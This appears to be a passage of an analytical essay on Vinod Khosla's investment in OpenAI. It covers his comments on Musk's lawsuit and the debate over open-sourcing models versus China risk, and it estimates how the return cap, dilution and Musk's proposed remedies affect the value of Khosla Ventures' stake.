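He came close to admitting this in October 2024, when Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, asked him whether he had seen OpenAI's switch to a for-profit structure coming. Khosla replied that "it works the current way", but that it was "more constrained". He said nobody had anticipated needing money on this scale, and that at this scale a company must have "access to traditional markets". That is a reasonable view for an investor, but it treats the nonprofit's control as a constraint to loosen when it gets in the way, whereas in March he had presented that control as the point of the arrangement. By 2026 he was blurring the distinction between the nonprofit and the capped-profit company. He told Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could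 be* (2026) that he had invested in "a company that was a nonprofit", although his firm had invested in the capped-profit company.

Khosla was similarly relaxed about Microsoft. "It's a minority relationship," he said on Bloomberg Technology, and he called speculation about Microsoft's control "just plain false" (CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI-Microsoft relationship*). He was right about the ownership, but a minority stake doesn't settle who has control, as Novo Nordisk on his own list shows. Microsoft could not give the board orders, but it could make some decisions very hard for the board to carry out. Musk pointed out in his complaint that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its $10 billion commitment when the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft also offered jobs to any staff who left, and it later gained a nonvoting seat on the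 board. But the nonprofit's board kept the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license would not have covered that technology.

### Sutskever's email

Khosla's argument about openness relied on an email from Sutskever to Musk that OpenAI had published the day before. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered, "Yup."

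In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever gave safety as his reason. He argued that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough computing power could use it to build a dangerous AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right policy in the short term because it helped with recruiting.

The email is good evidence for Khosla's case. Musk accepted, before making most of his donations, that OpenAI would one day share less, so he can hardly have believed that it had promised to publish everything forever. The founders had also qualified their promise in the certificate of incorporation, committing to open source technology only "when applicable".

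But in his complaint, Musk described an agreement to be open except where safety required otherwise. He alleged that OpenAI had closed GPT-4 for commercial reasons, since Microsoft could not make a fortune selling a model that anyone could have for free. Sutskever's email doesn't address that allegation, because it concerns closing for safety. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding the details, which partly supports each side. Musk could also show that OpenAI's practice had changed. It had released GPT-2 in full in 2019 despite warning that people could misuse it, and it had described GPT-3 in a detailed paper even though it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft.

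Musk acknowledged at the trial that xAI had not open-sourced its newest models, according to The Mendocino Voice. This makes it harder to believe that he cared about openness for its own sake.

### Andreessen, LeCun and the China argument

Khosla's own case for closed models was about China, and he did not share the fear behind Sutskever's email. According to Fortune (2023), he said in December 2023 that a sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid, and that China was a risk "orders of magnitude" higher.

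Khosla made his case for closed models in an argument with Marc Andreessen on the weekend after Musk sued. Confino (2024) followed the exchange post by post in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. When Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source, Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He wrote that AI was "more serious for national security" than the atomic bomb and that the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

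Andreessen answered by taking the analogy literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, OpenAI should have had security clearances, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead, he said, it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said Chinese agents could bribe the cleaners to plug in USB sticks, and he assumed China was already getting "nightly downloads" of everything the American labs produced. He then called the whole line of thought absurd, arguing that AI is "math", not a weapon, and that companies, independent developers and open source communities should all be free to pursue it.

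Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that nobody wanted to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open AI, some of them on grounds of military and economic security. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released its own models openly. He was right that only one side wanted restrictions, and Khosla later confirmed that he did. "We shouldn't allow open sourcing of state-of-the-art models," he told Albergotti in October 2024, "but only state-of-the-art models." On Bloomberg Technology, Khosla had called for export controls on such models as strict as those on nuclear technology (CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls*), while describing himself as a fan of open source in almost all other areas.

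Andreessen's point about security was a stronger objection. If China can steal the models, closing them keeps them from American researchers and small companies but not from China. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work, and Khosla partly conceded the point. He wrote that the government should provide "national cyber help and protection" for the most advanced AI and require labs to accept it. This answers the objection in principle, but closed models would then protect the United States only if the labs were secure, and he offered no evidence that OpenAI was. The Manhattan Project was also a government program, whereas Khosla told Albergotti that capitalists should take the risks in AI because governments are too slow.

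The China argument also doesn't fully answer Musk's suit. It could justify closing a model for the public's benefit, which OpenAI's certificate of incorporation arguably allows. But it would justify secrecy at any American AI company, charitable or not, and it doesn't show that OpenAI closed GPT-4 out of fear of China.

Khosla had not changed his mind by March 2026, when he told Fortune that whoever wins the AI race will win "the race for socioeconomic power and influence globally". By then, as Gordon reported, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had released open models that came close to the leading American ones, and Airbnb was running its customer service chatbot on a model from China's Alibaba. Keeping the best American models closed had not prevented this, and Chinese companies were winning users abroad by giving their models away. If the race is for influence,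 American companies have a reason to release good open models too. Khosla's narrower point holds up better, because an American lab that published its very best model would help its Chinese competitors close any remaining gap.

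## What the lawsuit put at risk for Khosla Ventures

Khosla has also said he invested in OpenAI partly out of fear of China. He told Fortune in 2026 that the Chinese search company Baidu had set up near Google's campus and was hiring engineers there to build Chinese AI, and that he "thought there needed to be another AI effort in the West". Lichtenberg calls this reasoning more geopolitical than financial. But Khosla was investing other people's money as well as his own firm's, and by the time he posted about Musk, the stake was worth as much as $4 billion on paper.

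### The first check

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation, Lazarus (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*. Khosla has often said that this was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He wrote an apologetic letter about it to his limited partners, the outside investors whose money the firm manages. "We didn't ask for permission," he told Joaquin (2024) in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*. He recalled admitting in the letter that the investment was large and risky and made no sense, and telling the partners that the firm was making it anyway.

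Khosla has given two dates for the deal. In March 2024 he told Preet Bharara's CAFE podcast that his firm had invested in 2018. *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023) reports that he had said a few months earlier that it wrote the check in 2019. Both may be right. Altman had a term sheet by August 2018, but the company launched only in March 2019, so the firm probably committed in 2018 and paid by 2019.

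Khosla invested in OpenAI's capped-profit company, but Joaquin and Lazarus both describe OpenAI as a nonprofit at the time. Khosla made the same mistake in his comments to Fortune.

On the podcast, Khosla said of his general approach to such bets, "I don't mind a 90% probability of failure," if there was a 10 percent chance of creating an OpenAI. He gave no figure for the return. If failure meant losing everything and success meant the full 100-fold return allowed under OpenAI's profit cap, the expected return would be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or ten times the stake, which is $500 million on $50 million.

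That is the most those odds could yield, since the cap limited returns to 100 times the investment and a success might have paid much less. Still, with a 100-fold return, even a 1 percent chance of success would have been enough to break even on average. If the odds were roughly right, the bet looks less reckless than the letter suggested. But Khosla had little way to check them. He called OpenAI "almost impossible to diligence" because of its unusual structure, and he told Joaquin that he had no idea when AI would take off. He just assumed that if the technology made a profit, "somehow we'd make a return".

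### The cap and its removal

OpenAI explained in 2019 that it negotiated the cap separately with each investor. Fortune (2019) confirmed that Khosla Ventures, unlike Microsoft, was part of the first round, which limited returns to 100 times the investment. Khosla's $50 million could therefore return at most $5 billion.

Mathews reported that The Information put the firm's stake at 5 percent, which is what $50 million buys at a valuation of $1 billion. Without dilution, that stake would have reached the $5 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. The table shows what an undiluted 5 percent would have been worth as OpenAI's valuation rose, and the smallest share that would have reached the cap. The last two rows are from after OpenAI abolished the cap.

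| | OpenAI's valuation | Undiluted 5% | Share worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (estimate) | about $80 billion | $4 billion | 6.3% |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $7.9 billion | 3.2% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $25 billion | 1.0% |
| Spring 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | 0.6% |
| Late 2026 (target) | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | 0.4% |

The figure for early 2024 is the least reliable. It comes from an unsigned web page, *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), which says that employees sold shares at a valuation of about $80 billion at some point before October 2024. The third column gives upper limits, because headline valuations reflect the price of the newest shares, and a buyer would have paid less for an old stake close to its cap.

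In March 2024, Khosla Ventures had up to $4 billion to lose. If its share had not been diluted, it could gain only about $1 billion more before reaching the cap. Seven months later, the cap would have cost an undiluted holder nearly $3 billion.

OpenAI may already have loosened the cap by then. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* says that in 2023 OpenAI reportedly arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If that applied to the first round, Khosla's limit would have risen from $5 billion to $6 billion in 2025 and $7.2 billion in 2026. The October 2025 restructuring replaced capped interests with ordinary stock, so the cap no longer applied. At the spring 2026 valuation, the original cap would have limited Khosla Ventures' return unless its share had fallen below 0.6 percent.

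### Dilution and later purchases

Khosla Ventures' share of OpenAI has certainly fallen, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock since 2019. Its three big rounds from October 2024 to spring 2026 raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, $40 billion at $300 billion and $122 billion at $852 billion. If those valuations include the new money, the rounds would have cut a 5 percent stake to about 3.6 percent. Microsoft had earlier acquired roughly a third of the company, and if that diluted every existing holder proportionally, Khosla's stake would now be about 2.4 percent. Stock for employees and the OpenAI Foundation would have reduced it further.

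A reasonable guess is therefore that Khosla Ventures owns between 1 and 2.5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $9 billion to $21 billion at the spring 2026 valuation. Under the original cap, the firm could have received at most $5 billion. The 1 to 2.5 percent range assumes that OpenAI did not greatly reduce early investors' stakes in return for lifting their caps when it exchanged their interests for stock. Different exchange terms could change the estimate a lot.

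Published figures for the stake vary widely. Lazarus says only that people suspect it is worth billions. Lichtenberg writes that the bet is "now worth several hundred billion more", which can be true only of OpenAI as a whole. *The $852B Cap Table Mess* lists the investment at 30 times its cost, or $1.5 billion, at the 2026 valuation. But the same page gives the same multiple for April 2023, when OpenAI was worth about a thirtieth as much, so the number was probably never updated.

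Khosla Ventures has also bought more of OpenAI. In October 2024 it raised $405 million for a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up to make a single investment, to join the $6.6 billion round. Binance (2024), relaying a report that cited a regulatory filing, said the money came partly from outside investors. At OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, $405 million would have bought about 0.26 percent of the company, roughly a twentieth of the share the firm got in 2019 for an eighth of the money.

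Musk had filed his federal suit two months earlier, so Khosla was raising money for OpenAI while a court considered whether its structure was lawful. He evidently expected Musk to lose, or at least thought the price justified the risk. Sequoia Capital, another early backer, did not join the round, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures may be* (2024).

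*The $852B Cap Table Mess* also lists Khosla Ventures among the buyers in April 2023. But the firm may not have bought enough in every round to keep its share. *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025) describes early backers losing out to new partners in the 2025 fundraising.

Khosla Ventures gets none of this in cash until it can sell its stake. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI*) but later delayed it to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In September 2026, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had secured about $11 billion by the start of December (Faisal, *OpenAI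 Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026). The bottom row of the table therefore shows a valuation at which OpenAI has had trouble raising money.

### What Musk's remedies would have done to the stake

When Khosla wrote his posts, news coverage focused on Musk's demand that OpenAI open its research and technology to the public. That would have left Khosla Ventures with the same share of a less valuable company. OpenAI makes much of its money by selling access to models that its competitors cannot copy. If it had to publish them, any cloud company could offer the same models for little more than the cost of running them. OpenAI would have kept its staff, its computing deals and ChatGPT's existing users, so the stake would still have been worth something. The size of the loss would have depended on whether the order also covered future models, since GPT-4 was going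 to be out of date within a year or two.

By 2026 Musk's demands threatened investors more directly. Analytics Drift reported that he wanted the court to unwind the 2025 recapitalization. The narrowest version of this would have restored the capped-profit company, including its cap on investors' returns. On the estimate above, the value of Khosla's original stake would have fallen from between $9 billion and $21 billion to at most $5 billion, or $7.2 billion if the yearly increases applied. That would still have been a very large return, and Khosla had originally agreed to the cap.

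Dismantling the for-profit company would have been much worse for him. The court would have had to decide whether investors got their money back, received some share of the gains or got nothing. Those who had put in $122 billion a few months earlier would have fought hard over that decision. This outcome would have been the most damaging for Khosla Ventures, but it was probably also the least likely, because a judge might well have been reluctant to start that fight.

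The potential loss from Musk's claim for up to $150 billion is easier to estimate. If OpenAI had paid the full amount without any contribution from Microsoft, it would have lost about 18 percent of its $852 billion value. A 2 percent stake would have lost about $3 billion.

The effect of removing Altman and Brockman is harder to estimate. Khosla had seen something similar in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. Mathews wrote that investors' shares could easily have become worthless if Altman had not returned. A repeat in 2026 would probably have done less damage, because OpenAI had far more money and customers by then, and employees who quit would have given up valuable stock. Khosla takes departures calmly when Altman stays. After the chief technology officer and several founders left in 2024, he told Business Insider that OpenAI was reorganizing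 for "agility and speed".

PBS noted during the trial that any of these orders could also have derailed the public offering. A venture fund eventually has to return cash to its limited partners, so a long delay hurts it even if the shares keep their value. The jury's verdict removed most of this risk, but some remained because Musk planned to appeal.

### How far the stake should count against him

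Khosla openly sided with OpenAI in his posts and did not hide his interest, but he did not mention that he might have billions of dollars at stake or that the stake was close to its cap. He also has a duty to look after his limited partners' investment, and defending OpenAI in public is arguably part of that duty. He would personally receive only part of any gain, because limited partners take most of a fund's profits.

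Khosla had other reasons to stand by OpenAI. He is close to Altman, and the investment is his firm's best advertisement. In July 2026, two months after the verdict, Khosla Ventures was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion, the most in its history, according to *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever* (Dina, 2026). Its previous set of funds totaled about $4 billion, less than the maximum the OpenAI investment alone could have returned under the original cap.

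Khosla's financial interest in OpenAI was also much larger in 2026 than in 2024. By the time of his Fortune interview, the cap on investors' returns was gone and OpenAI was preparing to go public. He and Musk had also since fallen out over Donald Trump. The interview therefore deserves more caution than his earlier posts, even where it repeats them.

Khosla told Joaquin that he had argued to senators, a national security adviser and the CIA for his proposed ban on open-sourcing the most advanced models. He may well be sincere about China, but such a ban would also have protected OpenAI from competition from free models. Both his stated principle and his financial interest gave him reason to support the ban, so his support doesn't show which of them moved him.

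The people arguing with Khosla also had a financial interest, Musk through xAI and LeCun through Meta. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, co-led OpenAI's 2026 round, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round*, and *The $852B Cap Table Mess* reports that it bought shares in 2023. If it did, Andreessen was arguing against the interest of that holding when he attacked Khosla over open source. But a firm with many startups also gains when they can build on free models, so it is hard to say which way his interests ran overall.

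Khosla's stake in OpenAI matters very little for claims that anyone can check. Musk's emails show what he pledged and what control he wanted, and it is public knowledge that the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a drug company. The stake matters mainly where Khosla is the only witness, most clearly on his reasons for investing. He had been warning about Chinese AI in print since at least September 2023, before Musk sued but four years after he invested in OpenAI. His letter to his limited partners would be better evidence if he published it, because he wrote it before he knew how the investment would turn out.

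Khosla said in the 2026 interview that after Musk stopped paying, Altman had to look elsewhere for money and "there was no other source". But Khosla was not the only willing investor. Reid Hoffman's foundation invested in the same round, and Microsoft agreed to put in twenty times as much as Khosla about four months after OpenAI announced the round. Brockman's January 2018 email about investors' appetite also suggests that others were interested. Still, Khosla may have been the first venture capitalist willing to take the risk, and his money may have made the others more comfortable.

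Khosla was more candid in late 2023, when he told The Information that his firm had invested without considering that the nonprofit's board, not Altman, was ultimately in charge. "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't," he said, explaining that he had relied on his relationship with Altman. OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with a large purple box about the mission, and another provision specified that the nonprofit kept control. The admission is believable because it embarrasses him. It also weakens his later assurance that he had never felt misled, since he had trusted Altman instead of thinking hard about the terms.
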